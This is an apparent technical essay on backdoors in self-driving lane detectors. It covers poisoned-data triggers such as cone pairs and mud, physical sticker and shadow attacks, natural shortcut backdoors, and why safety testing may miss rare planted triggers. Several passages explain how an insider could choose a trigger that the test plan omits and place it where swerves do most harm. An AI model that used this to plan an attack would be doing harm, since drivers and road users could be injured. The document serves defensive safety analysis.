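The cone study makes the most realistic assumptions. Han and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving systems commonly pay outside companies to annotate their images, and that a malicious data vendor or annotation company could poison the dataset. A vendor is better placed to do this because it supplies the photographs, and could edit cones into them or photograph real cones. An annotator usually returns only the labels, so it would have to wait for images that already contain the trigger, and the trigger is chosen so that almost no such images exist. An annotator could instead choose a more common object as the trigger, but this would cause more accidental activations.

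DBALD assumes that the attacker knows the model, but the attack depends little on this. When Liao and colleagues chose the positions with one model and attacked another, the score was 71%, compared with 77% for positions chosen with the attacked model and 69% for random ones. The amount of data the attacker must poison is a bigger obstacle. Ten per cent of TuSimple is only 363 images, but a carmaker's own dataset may contain millions, and few outsiders could alter a tenth of it unnoticed. Even the 0.55% poisoned in the cone study would be 5,500 images in a set of one million if the attack depends on the share of images poisoned, though 20 might still be enough if it depends on the number. The studies don't show which matters, because each varied the number of poisoned images in a dataset of fixed size.

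No real case of a planted trigger in a vehicle is publicly known. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) state that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They write that most publicly disclosed cases of poisoning are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Tests of models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods revealed no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems.

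This is only partly reassuring, because carmakers don't normally put their production models in public repositories, and a well-chosen trigger would produce few symptoms until someone used it. Reese and colleagues also consider insiders a serious risk, because they already have access to the data. They cite an allegation that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Deliberate interference with training is therefore a practical concern, although the known examples don't involve lane detectors or hidden triggers.

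### Road markings that need no poisoning

An attacker can also mislead a lane detector without touching its training data. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a test in which researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. A Tesla detected them as the continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming one. Making a real line disappear was harder and required patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a white strip 1 cm wide and 1.5 metres long was enough for a Tesla Model S to detect a false lane. In a junction test, similar markings led the car 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at about 40 km/h. Tesla confirmed the effect and replied that drivers must pay full attention. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of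 Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses sunlight instead of markings. Slots in a canopy on private land let through bright stripes of light onto the shaded road, and in a real-world test a car with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device followed them out of its lane and hit a barrier. These attacks exploit how readily the models detect lines after ordinary training, so a strip of lost tape or a badly placed awning could have the same effect without an attacker.

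## Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

A lane detector could acquire a backdoor from ordinary training, without an attacker. If a feature of the scene happens to coincide with one answer in the training data, the model may learn to give that answer whenever the feature appears. Researchers have found many such backdoors in untampered image classifiers. The evidence for lane detectors is only indirect, because nobody appears to have published a search for natural backdoors in them.

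### How a coincidence becomes a shortcut

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses the common example of waterbirds, many of which are photographed with water in the background. A model can get most of these photographs right by recognising water, but it will then tend to do worse on a waterbird standing on land. Researchers call the water a shortcut and its link with the answer a spurious correlation. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), models learned a shortcut more easily the more closely it coincided with the right answer.

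*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) also attributes the effect of planted triggers to shortcut learning. The attacker adds the correlation that the model learns to the training data, rather than relying on one that is there by chance.

Cues other than paint can also be useful. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), parked cars strongly influenced an NVIDIA steering network on a road with no painted lanes, where a human driver would use them too. Such a cue becomes dangerous if the model still follows it where it doesn't indicate the lane.

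### A constructed example with cones

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker collects 100,000 road images, of which 500 show traffic cones. All 500 come from roadworks where a temporary yellow line leads traffic to the left while the old white line continues straight. The annotators correctly mark the yellow line every time.

A model can get these images right by learning that yellow lines override white ones, or by learning that lanes shift left wherever there are cones. Both rules fit all 500 images, so training could produce either. A model that learned the cone rule could report a left shift on a straight road where workers had put out cones while trimming a hedge.

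Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the carmaker sets aside a tenth of the images for testing, about 50 of them will show cones, and the lane will shift left in every one.

If the old white line were gone and the only visible paint turned left with the lane, the model could trace that paint and would have little need for the cones. Accidental backdoors therefore seem most likely where the paint is worn, missing or contradictory and the model needs another cue.

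Real lane datasets have strong biases. *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling* (2022) reports that almost all lane lines in the CULane dataset are straight. This shortage of bends handicaps curve-fitting models, but it is a general weakness and not a backdoor, because it doesn't link a wrong answer to any particular object.

### 315 backdoors in 56 ordinary models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without asking how it got there. A model f has one if someone can find a trigger, meaning a function g that alters an input x, with these four properties:

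- **Functionality:** f is accurate on unaltered inputs.
- **Exploitability:** f gives a chosen wrong answer, yₜ, for the altered input g(x).
- **Uniformity:** the same g works on most of the inputs under attack.
- **Stable human perception:** a person would give the same answer for g(x) as for x.

Both the planted pair of cones and the cones in the invented example could meet this definition, because a person who sees cones beside a straight lane still sees the lane as straight.

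"Natural" here refers to the model's training, and the trigger may be quite unnatural. Many of the triggers that Tao and colleagues found are computed patterns, which makes them similar to adversarial examples. An attacker usually computes an adversarial example for a single input, whereas the trigger of a natural backdoor works on many. Universal adversarial perturbations are single patterns that also fool a model on many inputs, but Tao and colleagues separate them from natural backdoors because they have no target answer and must be almost invisible. The distinction is slight and matters little to a safety engineer, who mainly needs to know whether one fixed change causes errors in many scenes.

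Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for program code. They used 20 known types of planted backdoor as a guide and looked for an unplanted counterpart to each. Their search adjusts a trigger repeatedly to minimise

average error of f(g(x)) relative to yₜ + λ × penalty for the size of the change

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One trigger was a patch covering 0.9% of the picture. When they added it to 50,000 test images, a standard classifier chose the target category for 94% of them. In a model that judges film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

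Three existing scanners, designed to find planted backdoors, found 24, 53 and 65 of these weaknesses. They found only patch triggers, while Tao and colleagues searched for a wider range of changes, which explains much of the gap between their count and the scanners' counts.

The definition's requirement about human perception is also weaker in practice, because Tao and colleagues limited the size of each change instead of asking people what they saw. Their "composite" triggers, which fill half the picture with material from another category, succeeded 99.95% of the time on 20 of the image models, but a person might well change their answer too when half the picture shows something else.

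### Why the training data is the main suspect

To look for the cause, Tao and colleagues took eight classifiers with different architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They computed triggers that worked on three of the models and then tried them on the other five. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. The least effective type succeeded about half the time on three of the models, compared with 10% for random guessing. Because the models shared training data, Tao and colleagues concluded that the dataset was the main cause.

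They also retrained one model several times, changing a single setting each time, such as the learning rate, and the triggers remained effective. Triggers computed from one family of architectures generally worked better on models in that family, so architecture has some influence.

This is good evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The named models are all convolutional networks, which might share weaknesses regardless of their training data. A more direct test would keep the architecture fixed and remove a suspected coincidence from the training set.

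If the data is the main cause, a carmaker can't rely on a second lane detector to catch the first one's mistakes. Two suppliers could train quite different models on the same images and end up with the same backdoor, so both models would detect the same wrong line.

### Computed patches and ordinary objects

In the final report of the US programme on backdoors, Reese and colleagues describe tests on poisoned and clean traffic-sign models that give reason to doubt that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. The testers computed patches of the same form as the planted triggers, which were small shapes covering 5% to 15% of the sign. After excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, they found that none of the small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

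The testers also replaced the computed patterns with other content. Small patches of random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had a success rate below 10%, although plain black ones sometimes did better. So a patch of the right size in the right place usually did little unless someone had computed its pattern. The patterns that wind and roadworks create are not computed, so the 315 backdoors are weak evidence that ordinary objects will trigger a lane detector.

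These results don't directly contradict those of Tao and colleagues, who searched for many more types of trigger. The traffic-sign models had also received varying amounts of training against computed attacks, which may have made them harder to fool.

### Triggers made from jeans and chairs

Ordinary objects can become effective triggers if someone changes the labels of images that contain them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) searches public image collections for objects that often appear together. It represents each dataset as a network of objects, where the link between two objects records how many images contain both. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. The triggers found this way include jeans, wheels and chairs.

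They then relabelled the images that contained the trigger. For example, pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas that also showed jeans all received the same wrong label. Models trained on the three best triggers from one collection predicted the attacker's label for 68% of images with the trigger and were right on 72% of images without it. Models trained without the relabelled images were right on 79% and never predicted the attacker's label, so the backdoor did not come from the objects appearing together alone. Despite the paper's title, these triggers are planted, because they depend on false labels.

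The method would still help a dishonest annotator find an object that already appears in enough photographs. However, Wenger and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training data, and a carmaker would probably notice a seven-point fall in accuracy.

### Hats, tennis balls and the limits of detection

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They define a feature as any function that returns 1 if something is present in an image and 0 if it isn't, so the definition covers both cat ears and planted triggers.

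In their first example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label, "cat". A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But someone who liked photographing cats in hats could have contributed similar pictures innocently.

Their second example needs no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". This example is less convincing because the picture now contains a tennis ball, and a person might accept the label. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a finding that deer antlers make models more likely to predict "deer" for pictures from other categories, which is more clearly a mistake.

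They conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, for example that triggers are small or that poisoned images look unusual inside the model. Their own detection algorithm assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that no method can detect every backdoor without knowing something about the attacker, unless the set of possible data values is very small. The proof does not rule out methods that work against particular attacks.

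The same argument applies to lane detection, where a careless annotator's images can match an attacker's. It holds even when the annotations are correct. A malicious data vendor could deliberately photograph cones only at roadworks where the lane shifts left and deliver the same 500 correctly annotated images that the honest carmaker has in the invented example.

An engineer has more evidence when the annotations are wrong, as in Han and colleagues' attack, because they can compare the annotated lanes with the paint on the road. This comparison also relies on an assumption that lanes follow the paint, which is safe on most roads.

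### What follows for a hazard analyst

According to this argument, an analyst can learn only a limited amount about a trigger's origin, so the security team may have to establish it from purchase records or access logs. An engineer can still test whether the model fails by putting cones beside a straight lane and checking whether the detected lines move.

The analyst also can't expect a general-purpose tool to list every trigger in a model, because someone has to decide which features should affect the predicted lane lines. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about driving planners. It argues that training statistics can't separate a true cause from a coincidence that holds everywhere in the data, so it uses physics as an outside check. The method flags an object that strongly influences the planned path but couldn't physically matter, for instance because it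 is stationary and well away from the car's path.

That check would be unreliable for cones, because a cone outside the car's path may look irrelevant even though cones mark where the lane goes at roadworks. An engineer would need a rule based on knowledge of roads, for example that cones may change the lane's position only when they form a line across the old lane.

With such a rule, an analyst can measure how much the model's errors depend on the feature. Reese and colleagues describe a standard statistical test that compares error rates among cases with the same correct answer:

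S = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Here p is the error rate in n images with the feature, p′ is the rate in n′ images without it, and p\* is the rate in all the images. Suppose a detector fails on 30 of 100 images of straight roads with cones and on 50 of 1,000 without them. Then p is 0.30, p′ is 0.05 and S is about 9.2, but chance alone seldom produces a value above 2.

The programme's researchers tried this on a model that classifies satellite images. Its error rate for military facilities differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times, with a score of −14.3. The hour may not be the cause, since satellites could have photographed different places at different times. The same problem applies to cones, which tend to appear with yellow lines and narrow lanes. Comparing the same road with and without cones would be more reliable.

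### The closest evidence from driving

Object detectors, which find and label objects such as cars in a picture, are closer to lane detectors than classifiers are. In a controlled test with buses and trucks, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) found that detectors trained on datasets built with biases of 75% to 90% could come to depend too heavily on colour or background.

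*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) kept objects unchanged and replaced their backgrounds. Five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than before, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The test didn't include lanes, but if lane detectors reacted in the same way, unfamiliar surroundings would make them miss real lines more often than detect false ones, and a missed line is usually the safer error.

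End-to-end driving models also use shortcuts. Guo and colleagues found that in the SparseDrive planner, objects that could physically matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the planned path as those that couldn't. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a genuine cause did.

The best evidence about lanes comes from *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026). In NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for driving models, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues retrained two models that also draw a map of the road, using separate training and test areas. They compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen, although the old versions had usually seen the same places on other drives. The table shows how well the models drew lane centre lines. The score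 is the area that both the model and the true map mark as centre line, divided by the area that either marks.

| Model and part of the map | Original training areas | Separate training areas |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, visible | 0.324 | 0.129 |
| DiffusionDrive, not visible | 0.354 | 0.097 |
| Latent TransFuser, visible | 0.245 | 0.106 |
| Latent TransFuser, not visible | 0.263 | 0.073 |

With the original training areas, both models drew hidden centre lines slightly better than visible ones. The hidden lines weren't in the input, so the models must have matched the place to their training data and reproduced its layout. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had found a similar effect in models that draw lane dividers and road edges from sensor data.

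Recognising a place is a shortcut, but these results don't show a backdoor, because here the shortcut improves the model's output. If workers moved the lane, though, a model that has memorised the bend might keep drawing the old one, which could be dangerous. The place itself would then be the trigger. Poh and colleagues didn't test altered roads. A lane detector that detects only visible lines may also benefit less from memorising places than a model that must draw a whole map.

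A test like the one with buses and trucks could settle the question for lane detectors. Researchers could train one detector on images in which cones appear only where lanes shift left and another on images in which cones appear beside all kinds of lanes, then test both on the same straight roads with and without cones. If only the first detector shifted its predicted lines when cones were present, and did so on most of the roads, it would have a natural backdoor that any road crew could trigger by setting out cones.

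## Would the analysis and the test drives find a planted trigger?

An engineer who suspects that a lane detector depends on cones can easily test for it. A carmaker that doesn't know someone poisoned its training data won't have that suspicion, so it has to find the trigger through ordinary SOTIF work. It would probably find a mud trigger, or a natural one such as a shadow shaped like a lane line, but probably not the pair of cones, one upright and one fallen.

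### Four chances to find each trigger

Engineers might find a trigger when they go through lists of scenario factors, when they design tests, when they drive test cars on public roads, or when they monitor customers' cars after release. The prospects differ a lot between the three triggers:

| Chance to find it | Lane-like shadow | Mud | Upright and fallen cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor list in the 2019 specification | Absent, but its ingredients are there | Absent | Cones present, with no arrangement |
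| Designed tests | Likely, if the real paint stays visible | Likely, once someone thinks of dirty roads or lenses | Only by luck |
| Test driving | Almost certain | Almost certain on varied routes | Very unlikely |
| Field monitoring | Likely, as failures recur at the same place and time of day | Likely, as failures cluster in wet weather | Unlikely before someone uses it |

The list comes from an annex in which ISO (2019) gave examples of factors for building scenarios and warned that they were not comprehensive. The list omits shadows but includes "fine" weather, "early morning" and "guardrail", and an engineer who combined these would get a guardrail's shadow across the road. In a separate annex on testing perception systems, ISO suggests overtaking a line of trucks whose long shadows cover the passing lane.

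Mud is missing too, and the nearest entries are wet and gravel roads. However, the mud backdoor also reacts to dirt on the camera, which carmakers have an ordinary reason to test. In the 2022 edition, ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of a possible cause of hazardous behaviour, and a muddy lens is similar. An engineer who runs this test will probably expect the detector to lose the lines. If it instead returns two clear lines in the wrong place, comparing them with the true lane will still reveal the error.

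The list does include "pylon", which means a traffic cone in some countries, and "construction site". But both are listed among objects off the roadway, while the trigger cones stand in the adjacent lane. So engineers are less likely to find the cone trigger than the other planted trigger, even though only the cone trigger is made of objects on the list.

### Why testing with cones doesn't test the pair

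ISO's definition of a triggering condition covers several conditions acting together, so the pair of cones can count as a triggering condition. The factor list has single items in eight groups, from climate to roadside objects, and an engineer builds a scenario by choosing from each group. ISO's example is a rainy day on a straight, wet road, with the car stopping, oncoming vehicles, and vehicles to its right.

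Choosing one option from each group gives about 22 million scenarios. Even if an engineer tested them all, with cones in every listed kind of weather and on every listed shape of road, the tests might never include a cone lying on its side.

Any test programme relies on examples that stand for many similar cases. If a detector traces the lane correctly past ten upright cones, an engineer will normally assume that it can also cope with nine, or with ten when one has fallen over. This assumption is fairly reasonable for natural weaknesses, because similar images tend to produce similar errors. For example, making a shadow slightly longer or paler usually changes its effect only slightly.

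A planted trigger breaks this assumption. If the cone backdoor works as Han and colleagues intended, the detector will trace the lane correctly past two upright cones, and also past the trigger pair when it is in the wrong position on the road. Each result makes the engineer more confident about cones without testing the arrangement that activates the backdoor.

The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted is more like a natural weakness in this respect, because it reacts to mud of almost any shape. Nearly any realistic patch of mud is therefore representative of the others.

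### Twenty-four tests for 4,096 combinations

Combinatorial testing is a common way to deal with large numbers of combinations, and the ISO standard's bibliography lists a report on it from NIST, the US standards institute. The method assumes that most failures depend on only one or two factors. Engineers therefore choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once.

As an illustration, suppose a test team does think about how cones are arranged, and describes each scene with six factors:

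| Factor | Four possible values |
|---|---|
| Number of cones | Two, three, five, ten |
| Posture | All upright, first one fallen, last one fallen, all fallen |
| Spacing | Almost touching, 1 metre, 3 metres, 10 metres |
| Position | Hard shoulder, edge of the car's lane, adjacent lane near the boundary, middle of the adjacent lane |
| Light | Sun, cloud, dusk, night |
| Road | Straight, left bend, right bend, crest |

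Six factors with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 240 pairs of values. Each test covers 15 of them, so the team needs at least 16 tests, and 24 well-chosen ones are enough.

Now suppose the trigger is two cones, the first one fallen, almost touching, on the adjacent lane near the boundary. It needs four factors to coincide but works in any light and on any road. Those four factors have 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Each test contains exactly one of them, so 24 tests can include at most 24 of the 256, or about 9%. The result depends heavily on how many factors the trigger needs:

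| Factors that must coincide | Possible combinations | Most that 24 tests can include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 2 | 16 | 16 (100%) |
| 3 | 64 | 24 (38%) |
| 4 | 256 | 24 (9%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 24 (2%) |
| 6 | 4,096 | 24 (0.6%) |

A single factor is enough to represent mud. If the team replaces one of the six factors with "dirt on the road" and includes mud as a value, mud will appear in at least four of the 24 tests, because it has to be paired with all four values of every other factor.

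The 9% is also an upper limit for an attacker who chooses the arrangement blindly. Someone who knew the test plan, such as an employee or a supplier, could pick a combination that it leaves out.

A team with a good simulator could run all 4,096 combinations instead of 24 tests, probably overnight. With 20 factors of four values each, there are more than a trillion combinations, but fewer than 4,000 tests can cover every combination of values for any four factors. If the cone pair were only a combination of known factors, more computing would solve the problem.

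*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes two reasons why a dangerous scenario may be unknown. Engineers may not have combined factors they know about, or they may not know about one of the factors. Computing helps only with the first problem. If a team's only entry for cones is "none, few, many, continuous row", it can run every combination on its list without testing a cone that has been knocked over.

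The simulator also has to draw the cones realistically enough to activate the backdoor. Lane detectors trained on real photographs can do much worse on simulated roads, and a planted trigger may also work less reliably there. If so, a correct result in simulation would be weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### What a million kilometres of driving can find

Test driving doesn't require anyone to think of the trigger first. The car only has to come across it. If a car meets a condition at an average rate of r times per kilometre, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one encounter in N kilometres is

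P = 1 − exp(−rN)

The formula follows from the chance of meeting nothing. In each kilometre this is about 1 − r when r is small, so over N kilometres it is about (1 − r)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−rN). For a test programme of a million kilometres, the results are:

| Average distance between encounters | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 100 | Practically 100% |
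| 1 million km | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million km | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion km | 0.001 | 0.1% |

In its 2019 specification, ISO calculates the distance needed for validation drives, at a confidence level of 0.63, as one divided by the incident rate. ISO adds that this distance may be impractically long, and suggests replacing part of it with expert knowledge and simulated kilometres.

Nobody has measured how often cars encounter these three triggers, but rough guesses are enough to tell the common ones from the rare ones. A car might encounter mud on the road or lens once every 10,000 kilometres, or about 100 times in a million kilometres. If the backdoor worked most of those times, the test drivers could hardly miss it. The real number depends on where they drive and whether they clean the cameras every morning, which many customers don't.

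A shadow doesn't cause a failure every time, so the chance of finding the problem in testing depends on the rate of failures. If shadows cause one dangerous swerve every 100,000 kilometres, as in the earlier example, the test drives should still produce about ten.

The cone pair might occur by chance once in a billion kilometres. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, since cones fall over and Han and colleagues looked for the pattern only in datasets. Even at one encounter every 10 million kilometres, a million kilometres of test driving would miss it nine times out of ten.

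Engineers can target their test drives, and ISO suggests collecting data in conditions that are rare in normal driving, such as dusk, tunnels, snow thrown up by a snowplough and poorly maintained roads with poor markings. This raises r for the targeted conditions, which probably include mud and shadows. It raises r only slightly for the cones unless the routes include many untidy roadworks.

ISO also suggests looking for events milder than failures to get more information from each kilometre. For automatic braking, this means recording situations where a collision was still some way off. A team testing lane keeping could record every moment when the detected lane moved abruptly, even if the car hardly reacted. A weakness with graded effects, such as sensitivity to shadows, should produce many of these milder events. A backdoor that needs an exact arrangement may produce few or none, because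 the detector behaves normally until that arrangement appears.

The formula is too optimistic for triggers tied to a place. ISO assumes that test drives may not cover every road, and notes that drivers normally repeat a small number of routes. Driving a million kilometres on the same 500 kilometres of motorway reveals a lot about the weather and light there, but it can't reveal the effect of a worn line beside an exit somewhere else. Encounters with such a trigger are not independent, so the number of different roads matters more than the distance driven.

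### After a million kilometres without an encounter

A test programme that never meets a condition still provides some evidence about how rare it is. The usual calculation asks how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of no encounters:

exp(−rN) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After a million kilometres without an encounter, engineers can be 95% confident that the encounter rate is below about three per million kilometres. The same calculation works for swerves, which are easier to count when nobody knows what the trigger looks like.

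This limit still allows many encounters across a large fleet. A million cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year cover 10 billion kilometres in total. At three encounters per million kilometres, they would meet the condition 30,000 times a year. To lower the limit to one per billion kilometres, the test cars would have to drive 3 billion kilometres without an encounter. In their review, Zhang and colleagues call traditional validation by mileage infeasible for automated driving, and conditions this rare are one reason.

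ISO allows for such a result in its concept of a validation target, a value engineers use to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of its examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, which a poisoned detector could easily pass.

For natural conditions, the 3/N limit is a reasonable limit on the risk that remains after testing. It assumes that the roads after release will resemble the roads during testing, and for shadows and mud they more or less will, because both occur during testing as well as after release.

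An attacker can change how often cars meet the cone pair. Cars may meet it once per billion kilometres for three years, and then every car on one stretch of road may meet it. No amount of earlier driving can establish an upper limit on the rate that day, because the attacker chooses it. The limit from earlier driving still holds for accidental encounters, so an engineer can correctly report that the pair is extremely rare, but this does not help determine whether it is dangerous.

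### How an attacker changes the risk estimate

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A simple estimate for one triggering condition is

risk per kilometre = r × p × s

where r is the exposure rate, p the probability that the system fails dangerously when it meets the condition, and s the average harm from such a failure.

If the cone pair occurs by chance once in a billion kilometres, the same fleet of a million cars would encounter it ten times a year. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would then cause nine swerves a year. If only one swerve in ten injures somebody, because most drivers correct the steering and most roads have room to spare, there would be 0.9 injury crashes a year. Many carmakers would give that low priority.

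Now an attacker sets out the cones on a blind bend with oncoming traffic, where ten cars with this detector pass in an hour. The backdoor still works 90% of the time, but half of the swerves injure somebody. That gives an estimated 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 injury crashes in that hour, as many as would be expected by chance in five years. In practice someone would probably stop the traffic after the first crash, but an attacker who wants to harm one particular driver needs only one crash.

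The attacker has changed two of the three terms. The exposure rate now depends on the attacker rather than the roads, and the harm is no longer averaged over ordinary places. The third term, p, was already high because the attacker trained the model that way.

The change in s matters because risk estimates often treat the triggering condition and the surrounding situation as unrelated. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 distinguishes between the occurrence of a triggering condition and exposure to a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm. If engineers use that exposure to argue for a lower risk, the standard requires them to consider the statistical dependence between the two.

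Natural conditions can also be dependent. Low sun, for example, coincides with commuter traffic in winter. Engineers can measure this dependence from fleet data and correct for it. An attacker makes the dependence about as strong as possible by putting the trigger only where a swerve would do the most damage, and engineers can't learn from past data where that will be.

A low exposure rate can also reduce testing. In 2019 ISO allowed developers of driver-assistance functions to lower the validation target based on how often cars are exposed to the hazardous situation. This is sensible for rare weather, but an attacker who chooses a rare pattern as the trigger gives engineers a reason to look for it less.

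There is no record of real attacks on lane detectors from which to estimate an attack frequency to use as r in the formula. That frequency would also depend on who has a motive and how well the carmaker guards its data. Security analysts mostly avoid this problem by rating how feasible an attack is instead of how frequent.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assesses safety and security risks side by side for camera-based perception. The safety half follows ISO 26262 and rates severity, exposure and controllability, while the security half rates impact and feasibility. The paper covers poisoned training images only in the security half, where it rates the attack as highly feasible and the risk as high.

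The feasibility rating seems too high for a carmaker's private dataset, which few outsiders can access. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. The method is still more informative than an exposure rate of one per billion kilometres, which would make the same attack look negligible.

### Whether finding the effect is enough

Safety engineers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that SOTIF only has to find the hazardous effect. A swerve is equally hazardous whether its cause is an attacker, a careless annotator or a coincidence in the data. An engineer who sees the detector fail beside a patch of mud can record mud as a triggering condition, restrict the function or improve the model, and test again, without knowing why the model learned to fail there.

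The reply clearly succeeds for the shadow, which has no motive behind it. It also succeeds for mud, and the normal remedy might remove the backdoor by accident. The team would probably collect more images of muddy roads and annotate them correctly. With enough of these images, the model would learn that mud is unrelated to where the lane goes, although the poisoned images would still be in the training set and would reinforce the backdoor.

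The team's next steps still depend on whether somebody planted the weakness to mud. A natural weakness is no reason to doubt the rest of the training data. If somebody planted it, the same person may have planted a second trigger that the tests have not found, and the carmaker may still be buying images from them. A team that treats the failure only as a dirty-road problem would miss its best warning of an attack. Wrong annotations on the muddy training images would be a strong reason to call in the security team.

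For the cone pair, the reply mostly fails. No one can find the effect until it occurs, and it probably won't occur during development because engineers have no practical reason to arrange the cones that way. The standard's definitions would not stop them from finding it.

The argument works better for limiting harm than for finding triggers. For instance, a safeguard that stops the car from crossing a solid road edge works even if nobody knows what misled the detector. But to judge whether the safeguard is good enough, the engineers need to know how often the detector fails, and their tests would show a failure rate of zero for the cones.

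Many planted triggers would fall between mud and the cone pair in how easy they are to find. A single fallen cone involves at most two factors, so a pairwise suite would include it if the cone's posture were a listed factor. Cars would also meet it far more often than the pair. As a rough guide, SOTIF methods should find a planted trigger if it depends on one or two listed factors, or if cars meet it by chance, on average, at least once in about a third of the test distance. In the second case, the chance of missing it is 5% or less. An attacker who knows this can choose a trigger that meets neither condition, but it will be harder to set up correctly on the road.

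### What field monitoring would show

After release, the fleet drives much further than any test programme, so even the cone pair might appear about ten times a year. ISO's measures for this phase include field monitoring of SOTIF incidents, but it is unclear whether anyone would recognise nine swerves, spread over a year and several countries, as the same problem.

In a Level 2 car, the driver would correct most of these failures, as apparently happened twice before the Mountain View crash, and might not report them. A shadow or a worn line causes repeated failures at one location, which are easy to spot on a map. Failures caused by mud would rise and fall with the weather, but those caused by the cones would have no place, season or time of day in common.

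If the cars saved images of all nine swerves, someone who compared them would see the cones in every one. An analyst who looked at only one image would see a cone blown over at roadworks and have little reason to be suspicious. An expert using the method of Adee and colleagues might well put a single swerve down to chance, which would be reasonable, but chance would be the wrong explanation for all nine together.

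Monitoring therefore has a real chance of finding a rare trigger, but it is slow and depends on good records. Customers are also exposed to the risk in the meantime. If an attacker uses the trigger before monitoring finds it, the carmaker learns about it from a crash.

### Proposals to treat attacks as triggering conditions

Several researchers have tried to include attacks in SOTIF analysis. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, mostly by researchers at Mitsubishi Electric. They analysed a car whose emergency braking uses radar, cameras and lidar. They used STPA, the method that starts from unsafe commands, to identify 21 unsafe control actions and 15 hazard scenarios.

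They then collected published attacks on such sensors, sorted them into 11 types by their effect, and matched the types to the hazard scenarios. This produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, an adversarial patch prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian, so the car doesn't brake. The researchers specified details such as the attacker's position only when they placed an attack in a particular driving scene. For these scenes they could use 278 variations of standard braking tests.

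In one simulated test, a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jammed the car's radar. Using radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late to avoid a crash, but it stopped in time when it also used the camera. The engineers could also compare design choices, such as how many consistent detections the software should require before trusting an object. Requiring two out of two led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, but the car sometimes braked too soon.

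The tools of SOTIF work well on attacks that engineers can describe. The attacks in this study all act on the sensors while the car is driving, and none involves poisoned training data. Engineers could easily add a hazard scenario for poisoning, such as "the camera returns a wrong lane because of a planted trigger". The next step, putting the trigger into the simulated scene, would be harder. Engineers can look up the effects of radar jamming and compute an adversarial patch from their own model, but they would have to guess the planted trigger because it is secret.

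*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) argues that research on adversarial examples, usually treated as part of cybersecurity, is connected to several open problems in SOTIF, including rare scenarios and the unexplained behaviour of AI models. It proposes using universal adversarial perturbations as practical test cases that simulate bad weather and sensor failures, and suggests fast forms of adversarial training to improve SOTIF. It also says that the area has received too little attention.

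Borrowing attacks as test cases is a good idea, but computed patterns probably can't stand in for weather or road features. Adversarial training didn't help lane detectors with the road features in the LanEvil tests. There is also little reason to expect computed patterns to resemble two traffic cones.

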